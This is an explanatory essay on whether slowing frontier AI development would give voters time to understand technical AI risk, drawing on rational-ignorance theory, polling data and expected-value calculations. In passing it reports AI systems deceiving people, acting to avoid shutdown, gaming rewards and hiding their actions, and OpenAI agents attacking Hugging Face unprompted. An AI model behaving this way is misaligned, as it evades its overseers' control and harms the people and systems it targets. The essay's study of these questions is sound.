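# Would slowing AI give the public time to understand its risks? Rational ignorance, epistocracy and the substitutes for voter knowledge

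## The case that slowing AI would give the public time to learn, and the objections

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few large companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them. A slowdown is any deliberate delay in training or releasing these systems, from weeks to years. People who want one usually argue that engineers and researchers need time to make the systems safe. Some also argue that the public needs time, because ordinary people will live with the results and so should understand the risks and have a say before the most powerful systems arrive. Critics doubt that the public would use the time this way. They reply that voters have little reason to learn about AI, that nobody can know enough about the effects of AI policy, or that the better informed should decide.

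The dispute is mainly about technical AI risk, meaning the risk of serious harm because advanced AI systems escape control, pursue unintended goals or give people dangerous capabilities. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding results they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system can learn to earn the reward in ways that nobody wanted. If it could also break into computers and hide what it was doing, it might be hard to stop. Even a perfectly obedient system could be misused, for example to help somebody build a biological weapon. Job losses are a separate matter, and a person can know a lot about AI and jobs while knowing nothing about technical AI risk.

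### Why a slowdown is a live question in late 2026

Campaigners were asking for a pause as early as 2023, and in 2026 the people who run AI companies began to ask for something similar. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that the leading companies work out a way to pause together so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) A day earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing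 AI development, so that society would have the option to buy time, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The calls in September were blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed him. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, reported that OpenAI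 now writes "safety cases" (explicit arguments that a system will be safe enough) before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly.

Politicians disagree about slowing AI. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying risk* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action to slow development. Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him a bit like a Trojan horse.

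Anthropic then made a small delay of its own. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. He also outlined possible legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay is six weeks or more, from November to January. It is mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

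Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. The proposals therefore range from six weeks to many years, which would give the public very different amounts of time to learn. Six weeks between November and January would include no federal election, and the next regular one is in November 2028.

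### The argument as a chain

Amodei's case for slowing down is mostly technical. He thinks that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public comes in afterwards and briefly, when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would bring more time for public deliberation. Edward Hughes, an AI researcher who commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, comes closer to a claim about learning: the benefits depend on understanding how many people use advanced AI together, and this understanding takes time to acquire. Neither of them sets out how the extra months would turn into better decisions. A full version of the argument needs four steps:

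1. Delay gives time. A slowdown postpones more dangerous systems, and so leaves longer to decide about them before the decisions become hard to reverse.
2. Time brings learning. By the time those systems arrive, citizens know more about technical AI risk than they would have known without the delay.
3. Learning brings informed opinion. What citizens have learned lets them form sound views about what governments and companies should do.
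4. Informed opinion brings better or more legitimate decisions.

The argument works only if all four steps hold. Someone who thought each step was 80% likely, and independent of the others, would give all four together about a 40% chance.

If one company slows down and its rivals carry on, the public may get little or no extra time, because a rival could build the dangerous system instead. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A coordinated slowdown would give the public more time. It may also help political institutions in particular, whose slowness Amodei compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

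In the last step, "better" and "legitimate" are different claims. A better decision has better results, while a legitimate one is a decision that people have good reason to accept because of how it was made, even if they would have chosen otherwise. Voters can legitimately make a bad decision, and a committee of experts might make a good one that it had no right to make. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries mostly about legitimacy. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the competition and asks whether the industry should be permitted to regulate itself. Anthropic's six weeks are a fair example of the problem because, whatever their merits, a company chose them and voters had no part in the decision.

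Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good answer to what anyone would do with the extra time. He now has an answer for alignment research, because companies employ people to do it and today's models give them plenty to study. That answer doesn't transfer easily to politics, since nobody employs the public to study AI risk. Anyone who argues for slowing AI so that the public can learn still has to explain how people would use the time.

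### Three objections

The best-known objection is rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than a person can expect it to be worth. The economist Anthony Downs set out the reasoning in the 1950s. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends fifty hours studying AI policy gets almost nothing back in the form of better policy. Bryan Caplan, another economist, goes further with what he calls rational irrationality, which means keeping comfortable false beliefs because a single voter loses almost nothing by being wrong. A person might dismiss AI risk because worrying about it feels foolish, or believe in it because they already dislike technology companies, and either way they wouldn't notice any harm from being mistaken. Both ideas count against the claim that more time would lead to more learning. Waiting longer doesn't reduce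 the effort of studying or make a single vote more likely to matter, so somebody with no reason to read about AI this year will probably have none next year either. The objection is weaker against knowledge that people pick up without effort, from the news or at work.

Other critics accept that citizens might study hard but doubt that it would help. Their claim, called political unknowledgeability, is that neither voters nor experts can reliably know what policies will do in a complex society. One reason is radical ignorance, which means not knowing that a relevant fact exists and so never considering whether it is worth looking for. If Congress ordered a one-year delay in training, researchers might move abroad, companies might put their effort into getting more out of existing models, or the least cautious developers might catch up, which is Anthropic's own worry about a slowdown without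 coordination. There may be other effects that nobody has thought of. If the claim is right, learning would not lead to informed opinion, since people could learn every available fact about AI systems and still not know which policy to support. Amodei and Lifland both follow the subject for a living and disagree about how long a slowdown would have to be. That is weak evidence for the objection, because one of them may be right.

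Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, for example by granting extra votes to those who pass a test or by letting an expert council veto laws. Its defenders can accept that a slowdown would teach the public something, but they dispute that this would lead to better decisions. After a year's delay, the average voter would still know far less than the specialists, whose judgment they think should count for more. They also reject the assumption that a decision is legitimate only if everyone has an equal say, and some argue that people's right to competent government outweighs any claim to an equal say. Applying epistocracy to AI would create a conflict of interest, because many of the people who know most about frontier systems work for the companies that sell them and hold shares in those companies.

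A critic cannot consistently make all of these objections at full strength. Epistocracy makes sense only if some people know what policies will do, and according to political unknowledgeability, no one does. Rational ignorance is compatible with either. The objections also count little against slowing AI for technical reasons, because if alignment researchers need two years, they need them whether or not the public learns anything in that time.

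### Substitutes for individual knowledge

Defenders of democracy have mostly given up hoping that every voter will study every question. Instead, they look for ways for people who know little to still end up with sensible opinions or laws.

The substitute for voter knowledge that takes the least effort is the information shortcut, also called a cue or heuristic, which is an easily obtained signal used in place of detailed knowledge. For example, a voter may judge an AI bill knowing only that a party she trusts has endorsed it. Another substitute is a trusted intermediary, a person or body whose judgment citizens adopt on questions they do not study themselves, as most people do with their doctor. Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators" might create one for AI. Outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.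 They would report incidents and check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Citizens could then rely on the findings without understanding the tests, provided they had good reason to trust the evaluators.

The remaining substitute is to have a few people do the learning. A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report. Its members have a reason to study that an ordinary voter lacks, because each is one of perhaps a hundred people or fewer, and the organisers set aside time for the work.

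A delay would probably help these substitutes to different degrees. An endorsement can reach millions of people overnight, but an intermediary needs time to build a record that people can check, and a minipublic needs months for recruitment, hearings and a report. All of them also need some public attention, if only enough for people to notice the endorsement or the report, and that attention may not last as long as the slowdown. Downs's issue-attention cycle describes how public interest in a problem surges and then fades, often before the problem is solved. The issue loses salience, the weight people give it compared with other issues, so someone can go on believing that AI is dangerous but stop caring about it when they vote.

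### What "informed mass opinion" might mean

Much of the disagreement about whether the public could ever be well informed on AI comes from people meaning different things by "well informed." Take a bill that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. On the most demanding reading, public opinion about the bill is informed if most people know what the evaluators would do, what risks they would look for, and what the bill would cost. A pollster could test this with a quiz.

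A looser reading asks only that most people hold the view they would hold if informed. They might have reached it through a party label or a hunch. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% of Americans gave the answer in the title. That figure reveals nothing about what the 64% know. Suppose, though, that all of them spent a year studying the matter and came out where they started. Their opinion would then pass on the looser reading, although nearly all of them might fail the quiz today. They might equally change their minds, and the only way to find out is to inform some people and compare them with the rest. (Even an unchanged 64% could hide a lot of movement, if as many people switched one way as the other.)

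One can also ask whether public decisions match what an informed public would want, regardless of what citizens actually know. Few airline passengers know how regulators certify an aircraft, but most would probably endorse the main rules if they looked into them. AI policy could likewise have good laws that hardly anyone can describe. People might also learn a great deal and form sound views, only for the government to ignore them.

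Whether the public-time argument succeeds may well depend on which of these readings is used. Rational ignorance is a serious problem for the hope that most people will know the facts. It is less of a problem for the idea that people could hold the views they would hold if informed, since a reliable cue might lead them to those views, and it may hardly affect decisions made by a minipublic or a competent regulator. Political unknowledgeability is harder to escape, because if nobody can tell what a policy will do, it is unclear what an informed public would want. An epistocrat could accept that decisions should match what an informed public would want and claim that rule by the knowledgeable best meets that standard.

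Supporters of the four-step chain would naturally read it as being about citizens in general learning. An advocate of a slowdown can argue for the more modest aim of decisions that an informed public would want, which is easier to defend. But the advocate then has to show that panels, evaluators and legislatures would use the extra time well and could not have done the same work without it.

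## Deciding what citizens would need to know, and measuring what they know now

Suppose Congress is about to vote on a one-year halt in training AI systems above a certain size, and a citizen wonders whether to support it. Her answer depends on how much risk she is willing to accept, how likely the systems are to escape control, and what the halt would do. At the next election she will also have to decide who deserves credit or blame. These questions require such different knowledge that asking whether the public "understands AI" in general makes little sense.

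### Four kinds of question

How much risk to accept is a question of values, which people can answer without a computer science degree. A retired bus driver has as much right as a machine learning researcher to say whether curing Alzheimer's disease five years sooner is worth a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. But he needs to know that this is the trade-off, and somebody else has to supply the numbers. Pollsters who ask only whether people want AI to be safe leave out the trade-off. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people by the AI policy group Fathom that included trade-offs. People first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, and then considered costs such as liability for companies or higher bills for taxpayers. As the headline suggests, they wanted guardrails but resisted some of the costs.

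The likelihood of loss of control, on the other hand, is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer. To judge it well, a person has to understand something about how developers train the systems, what the systems have done so far, and whether precautions that work on today's models will work on more capable ones. Specialists who have all this evidence still disagree. A citizen could get by with much less, but it would help her to know that programmers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and that AI systems can already deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown. Loss of control probably sounds like science fiction to someone who knows none of this.

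An expert on neural networks may have no idea what a halt would do. The effects depend on things like how far behind the rivals are and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, which are matters of espionage and diplomacy as much as computing. Citizens would also need some idea of who could enforce a halt. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 Americans whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Of these, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Many of the 33% had probably not given the matter much thought, though some may have been unsure because there are decent arguments for either.

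Accountability looks like the easiest of the four. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that even uninformed citizens know what life has been like under the current government and can reward or punish it accordingly. Another political scientist, Larry Bartels, replies in *The Irrational Electorate* that voters are bad at telling which parts of their lives politicians control. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast, and a few months later President Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened. Throughout the twentieth century, the president's party also lost votes in states hit by drought.

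AI would make this harder. After a serious accident, voters would need to know whether the company had ignored warnings and whether any official had the power to stop it. If a slowdown prevented the accident, they would notice only a year without better models. Bartels adds that voters judge the economy mostly by the election year and largely ignore the years before it. If they judge AI policy the same way, a government that accepts the drawbacks of caution now for safety later could easily lose votes even if its policy worked.

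Americans seem to think both facts and values belong in the debate. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how to divide future public debate about AI policy (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On average, respondents gave 57% to the science and 42% to the public's values.

### Estimating what an informed public would think

Political scientists use a method called simulated informed opinion to estimate what views people would hold if they were informed, without teaching them anything. They compare well-informed people with less informed people of the same age, income, education and so on, and assume that the less informed would think like their well-informed counterparts if they learned as much.

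Bartels used the method on votes for president in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). In simplified form, his model is:

P = Φ[K(a + bX) + (1 − K)(c + dX)]

P is the probability that a person supports a candidate or a policy. K is the person's knowledge, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and X stands for the person's demographic characteristics. The numbers a and b describe how those characteristics go with opinion among fully informed people, while c and d do the same for people who know nothing. Someone in between gets a blend of the two. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from a survey, then sets K to 1 for everybody and calculates each person's probability again:

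P at full knowledge = Φ(a + bX)

The difference between the two probabilities is the estimated effect of that person's ignorance, and the average difference across people is the estimated effect on public opinion.

In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a licence for training frontier AI, and sorts them by age and quiz score.

| Group | People | Support now | Predicted support at full knowledge |
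|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, high score | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Under 45, low score | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| 45 and over, high score | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 and over, low score | 400 | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 59% | 55% |

Each low-scoring group takes on the opinion of the high scorers of its own age. Among the 600 low scorers, support for the licence rises by 20 points in the young group and falls by 20 points in the older group, so total support changes by only four points. Asking the high scorers alone would have given a different result, 57.5% support, because most of them are young.

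Bartels' real results have a similar pattern. Using surveys from the six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, he found that people's actual vote probabilities differed from their fully informed ones by about ten percentage points on average. The average difference in the popular vote was smaller, at three points, but still enough to decide a close election. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

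Scott Althaus, in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), extended the method from elections to opinions on more than forty policy questions. He argued that polls can misrepresent what a society wants, because some social groups know much less about politics than others. His work is closer to what a slowdown would involve, since a person can know which party controls the Senate but nothing about the bill it is considering.

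A serious weakness of the method is that it compares people who are alike only in ways that the survey recorded. Those who follow politics closely may also be more curious, more trusting of institutions or less attached to authority than their neighbours of the same age and income. If these traits shape their opinions, the model wrongly attributes the effect of temperament to knowledge, and teaching the neighbours the same facts might not change their opinions. Adding more demographic questions doesn't solve this problem. The model also has to extrapolate, which is especially difficult when the subject is AI. Hardly any 70-year-old farmers know a lot about machine learning, so the model has to predict what they would think if they did from the opinions of people who are quite unlike them.

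An experiment can avoid the problem of hidden traits by choosing at random who learns a fact, so that differences in temperament can't explain the result. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen respondents a specific fact, such as that crime had been falling or that foreign aid takes up a tiny part of the federal budget. They were less keen on building prisons or on cutting aid than people who hadn't heard the fact. But an experiment of this kind tests one fact at a time, and someone has to choose it. The choice matters because a person might want a slowdown after learning that AI systems can deceive people, but not after learning how close behind Chinese companies are.

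### What Americans know about AI

Americans hear more about AI than they used to. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, the share who had heard or read "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 33%, 40% and then 47% in 2025. It was 48% in 2026, but Pew had slightly reworded the question, so the last change is hard to interpret. Awareness of AI chatbots has grown faster, with the share who had heard a lot about them rising from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. A chatbot is now the first technology that comes to mind for 29% of Americans when they think of AI, compared with 8% who think of robots and science fiction.

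The growth may be slowing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, using a different scale, found that 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in February and March 2026 and 76% in June and July, which is no real change. These measures are rough. Most of the same people took part both times, but the correlation between their two answers was only 0.56, so many gave a different answer four months later. The figures may also have changed since Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown in September.

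Hearing about AI has not taught people much about how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. Their write-up was mostly about attitudes, but *How do people think AI works?* (2026) uses their public data to report the answers on knowledge. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what LLM stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots). The table shows these results beside those of Eom and colleagues, who asked about AI's mistakes.

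| What people knew | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots write and answer questions in text | 86% | *How do people think AI works?* |
| An answer may be wrong even when it sounds definite | 74% | Eom and colleagues |
| AI can make things up even with an internet connection | 68% | Eom and colleagues |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 66% | Eom and colleagues |
| What it means for an AI to "hallucinate" | 51% | *How do people think AI works?* |
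| Chatbots learn to write by reading huge amounts of text | 39% | *How do people think AI works?* |
| What LLM stands for | 34% | YouGov |
| Chatbots answer by guessing which words come next | 28% | *How do people think AI works?* |

The question formats differ, so small gaps between the rows mean nothing. For example, it is easier to agree that AI may be wrong than to pick the right definition of hallucination out of four. Still, people are much better at answering questions about what chatbots do and how they fail than about how they work. This is roughly what one would expect if people learn from using chatbots, and 53% told Eom and colleagues that they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

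The most common mistake about how chatbots answer, made by 45%, was to think that they look up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought that chatbots follow a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each reply. The database answer is somewhat understandable, because many chatbots now search the web and people can watch them do it. But regular users did no better than anyone else on this question (27% were right), and they were slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means.

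Rutgers University has come closest to repeating a test of factual knowledge. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on its July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48% on average. People who use AI every day averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

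A score of 48% may understate what people know. Someone who tossed a coin over each statement would expect 50%, but a cautious person who marks the hard ones "not sure" can score below that while knowing quite a lot. People had that option in an earlier round, which used eight statements, three of them true, according to the Rutgers RAD Collaboratory. Because the number of statements changed from eight to 12, the two rounds also can't show whether knowledge rose or fell. This makes it harder to judge the public-time argument, whose second step is that people learn as time passes. The surveys show exposure, use and confidence all rising, but they have no comparable figures for actual knowledge at two dates.

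The gap between exposure and understanding should count against the argument, but not heavily. Almost every American has now heard of AI, and nearly half have heard a lot, yet most can't say how a chatbot produces an answer. More years of ordinary news and ordinary use probably won't teach them that. But the same people may have known even less in 2022. And most of what they have heard was presumably about chatbots, schools and jobs rather than technical AI risk, so the figures are weak evidence of how much they would learn if the risk itself became the news. The surveys also covered only Americans, while an international slowdown would depend on opinion elsewhere too, above all in China.

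### Which of these facts matter for a slowdown

The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom YouGov interviewed about its results, said that people don't need to know what LLM stands for to use one. They don't need to know it to vote on AI policy either, because learning that the letters mean "large language model" gives a person no more reason to support or oppose a halt. A pollster who used this question to test whether the public is informed would be measuring something close to familiarity with jargon.

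Knowing that chatbots predict words is more useful because it explains why they make things up, but it could also mislead. Someone might conclude that a machine that only guesses the next word can't be dangerous, although systems built this way can write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Knowing where a model's behaviour comes from is more important for judging loss of control. In the Searchlight data, 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how chatbots should write. If that were true, an engineer could fix a badly behaved system by finding the bad rule and deleting it.

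In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed with a related belief, that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." About 33% disagreed, and the rest took no side. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot waits for a question. But someone who believes the statement literally will find it hard to understand technical AI risks other than deliberate misuse. It would be worth asking people whether they have heard that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and whether this changed their minds.

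The most relevant test so far is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It included 16 questions about what AI could already do. About a quarter (24%) got at least 12 right, 61% got between eight and 11, and 15% got seven or fewer. Just under half knew that AI could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. The high scorers were also the most worried. Among them, 79% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task), compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of the low scorers.

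These comparisons between groups don't simulate informed opinion or show that a public with more knowledge would be more cautious, because they lack even the demographic adjustments that Bartels made. More than half of the high scorers had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not. The score may also partly measure suspicion of AI. Someone who expects the worst of AI could correctly answer that it can already deceive people without having read anything about it. However, the test did include some things that AI could not do, such as feel genuine emotions, which a person who believed everything would get wrong. The Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of advanced AI, and the result supports its position, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the survey.

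The result also depends on how one measures knowledge. People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were among the most relaxed about it, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. So did 39% of people with low scores on the test. Bartels' model would therefore probably predict a more cautious public if it used test scores, and a more permissive one if it used self-ratings. The test is the better measure, given how poorly confidence matched knowledge at Rutgers. But 52% of people who said they worked in AI or machine learning also supported unrestricted development, and one can't assume that they know less than the public does. They may know things that the 16 questions missed, or they may favor the technology because their income depends on it.

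In these surveys, pollsters asked almost nothing about what a slowdown would do. They asked what AI is, how it works and what it can do, and then whether people wanted regulation. They didn't ask whether people knew how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, how a government could check that a company had really stopped training, or how long the proposed delays would last. A quiz on those points would be short and cheap, and it would come closer to testing whether the public is ready to decide about a halt.

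## Working out whether it pays a citizen to learn

A citizen who wanted to do well on such a quiz would have to study for it. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that she would have almost no reason to if all she wanted was to cast a better vote. He assumed that a rational citizen votes for the party she expects to benefit her most, and asked how much effort she should put into finding out which party that is. For a great many citizens, he concluded, "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information" (quoted in OpenStax).

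### Downs's rule

His reasoning fits into a line of algebra. Suppose a citizen is going to vote anyway, and one of the two candidates would be better than the other by an amount B. If she doesn't study, she picks the better candidate with probability q₀. If she does, the probability rises to q₁, but the studying costs her c in time and effort. Her choice changes the result only when a single vote decides the election, which happens with probability p. Studying therefore pays if

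p × q₁ × B − c > p × q₀ × B

or, writing Δq for the improvement from q₀ to q₁,

p × B × Δq > c

In a national election p has about seven zeros after the decimal point, so the left-hand side is tiny unless B is enormous.

Downs also saw that a citizen does better to leave the studying to others, whether or not they do it. In a passage reproduced by Cafe Hayek (2017), he points out that if everyone else is well informed, she enjoys the results even if she doesn't study, and if everyone else is badly informed, she can't produce those results by herself. So every citizen might want the whole country to spend a weekend studying AI policy, and still nobody would do it.

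### How often one vote decides

The best-known estimates of p come from the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win the Electoral College by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put the chance as high as 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania, but so low in Maryland or Wyoming that voters there could ignore it.

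Some people who think voting is pointless put the chance of casting the deciding vote far lower, even at 10⁻⁹⁰. The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof against such numbers, which Gelman discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord shows that if the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, the chance is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. With 150 million voters, that minimum is 1 in 150 million in an even race and 1 in 750 million if the underdog has a 10% chance. The proof covers a simple majority vote, not the Electoral College, and the minimum is very small in a place like California, where the underdog has almost no chance. Still, 1 in 60 million is a reasonable figure for an average voter.

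### Selfish and altruistic voters

Suppose that fifty hours of reading about AI policy would raise a voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 60% to 70%, so that Δq is 0.1. If she values her time at $12 an hour, c is $600. Suppose too that she cares only about herself and would be $10,000 better off under the better candidate. The expected gain from studying is

$10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60,000,000 = $0.000017

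or about a six-hundredth of a cent. At $12 an hour, that would pay for five thousandths of a second of reading. For the full fifty hours to be worthwhile, the better candidate would have to be worth $360 billion to her personally.

The result changes completely if she cares about other people. Say the better candidate would bring each of 330 million Americans a benefit worth $1,000, and she counts a stranger's dollar as equal to her own. B is now $330 billion, and the expected gain is

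$330,000,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60,000,000 = $550

This is just short of the $600 cost. In a closely fought state she would clear it easily.

| Chance of deciding the election | Gain from study, selfish voter | Gain from study, altruistic voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 million (US average, 2008) | 0.0017 cents | $550 |
| 1 in 10 million (New Mexico, 2008) | 0.01 cents | $3,300 |
| 1 in 2 million (Pennsylvania, 2016) | 0.05 cents | $16,500 |

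Altruism makes such a difference because, as the number of voters grows, p falls roughly in proportion while the number of people who benefit rises. These effects nearly cancel out, so an altruist's vote isn't worthless in a large country. Gelman (2007), in *If anybody knows those Freakonomics people*, concludes that voting, and gathering information in order to vote well, are rational in large elections only to the extent that people are unselfish. He adds that in surveys voters choose the candidate they think will be better for the country. In his example, a candidate would improve life by $50 for each of 300 million Americans. That makes B $15 billion (his post has $1.5 billion, apparently a slip), and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $1,500.

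Hardly anybody values a stranger's dollar as much as their own, though. Ilya Somin, a law professor who has written extensively about voter ignorance, assumed in a model of voting that people care about a fellow citizen a thousandth as much as about themselves. With 300 million citizens, a $5,000 benefit for each of them and a 1 in 100 million chance of being decisive, a vote was worth $15, enough to justify a $10 trip to the polling station. Lindgren, in *Rational Voting*, objected that even a thousandth was far too high. It implied that an average voter would value certain victory for her candidate at $1.5 billion, and he thought $5,000 to $50,000 more plausible. A vote would then be worth at most a twentieth of a cent.

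Somin replied that people make small sacrifices for others on terms they would refuse for large ones. Someone who gives $100 to charity may not be willing to give $50,000 to do 500 times as much good. This is a fair defence of voting but not of studying, because fifty hours of reading is a much bigger sacrifice than a trip to the polls. Applying Somin's factor of a thousand to the $550 above reduces the gain from studying to 55 cents. Somin (2006) himself concludes in *Knowledge about Ignorance* that it is often rational to vote but irrational to become well informed first. A very generous person has another reason to skip the reading, since fifty hours of volunteering or $600 for a good charity would almost certainly help somebody.

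### When the election is about something else, and when everyone's life is at stake

So far B has covered everything the winner would do. Someone who studies only AI learns only about the part of B that depends on AI policy, and most elections are decided by prices, immigration, health care and the candidates themselves. The two candidates may have nearly the same AI policy, or the winner may ignore the policy she ran on. If there is a one in ten chance that the result makes the $1,000 difference through AI policy, the altruist's $550 becomes $55. A referendum on AI would avoid most of this reduction, because voters would be choosing the policy itself.

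Technical AI risk can raise the altruist's expected gain from studying again. If one candidate's policy would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and a life is valued at $10 million, the better candidate is worth $100,000 a person, or $33 trillion counting only Americans. The altruist's expected gain is then $55,000, or $5,500 after the one-in-ten discount, which is still about nine times the cost of studying. Counting the rest of the world would make the gain far larger.

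The selfish voter still has no reason to study. Her own share of the benefit is $100,000, which makes fifty hours of reading worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her. She could believe that AI might kill her and still be rational not to read a page about how to prevent it. Concern about AI risk therefore doesn't by itself give people a reason to learn about it, and the public-time argument depends on people caring at least a little about strangers.

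The altruist's calculation is also somewhat circular, because she gets a huge B only if she already thinks that extinction is a real possibility and that policy can affect it. Someone who has heard nothing about technical AI risk, or who dismisses it as science fiction, will use a small B and won't start reading, even though they may have the most to learn.

### What a slowdown changes in the calculation

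A slowdown does not change p, but its effect on c is uncertain. Given more time, journalists and teachers would probably find better ways to explain AI, and outside evaluators would publish reports that summarise the evidence. But AI will keep changing even during a slowdown, and someone who learned how the systems of 2026 worked might have to learn much of it again.

The clearest effect is on how many times a citizen can use what she learns. If she studies once and uses her knowledge in two elections, the altruist's expected gain doubles from $550 to $1,100, well above $600. If half of what she learned is out of date by the second election, the gain is still $825. The selfish voter's expected gain also doubles, but only from a six-hundredth of a cent to a three-hundredth, which is still far too little to make learning worthwhile.

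The first additional election matters more than later ones. If dangerous systems arrive before anyone can vote on them, B is zero for that purpose, so nobody has a reason to learn in order to vote. A two-year delay beginning in December 2026 would be just long enough to include the election of November 2028. So on Downs's reasoning, a long slowdown can improve the incentive to learn, but only for people who are already fairly altruistic.

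### Somin's case against deliberative democracy

Deliberative democrats think that citizens should discuss policies as well as vote, and should give reasons that others could accept. Many people who want society to have time to decide about AI probably have something like this in mind. Somin (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance*, uses Downs's model to argue that deliberative democracy can't work on any large scale.

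He begins with how much deliberation demands of a citizen. She needs to know the likely effects of each policy, and enough moral philosophy and logic to tell a legitimate argument from an illegitimate one. She has no reason to learn either, because her chance of deciding anything is 1 in 60 million. There is also too much to follow. Even an enthusiast could keep up with only a fraction of what the federal executive did in 2009, when it had 15 cabinet departments and 56 independent agencies and government corporations. When the House of Representatives passed a "cap and trade" bill to limit carbon emissions that year, a poll found that 24% of Americans knew it had to do with the environment, while 46% thought it was about health care or Wall Street.

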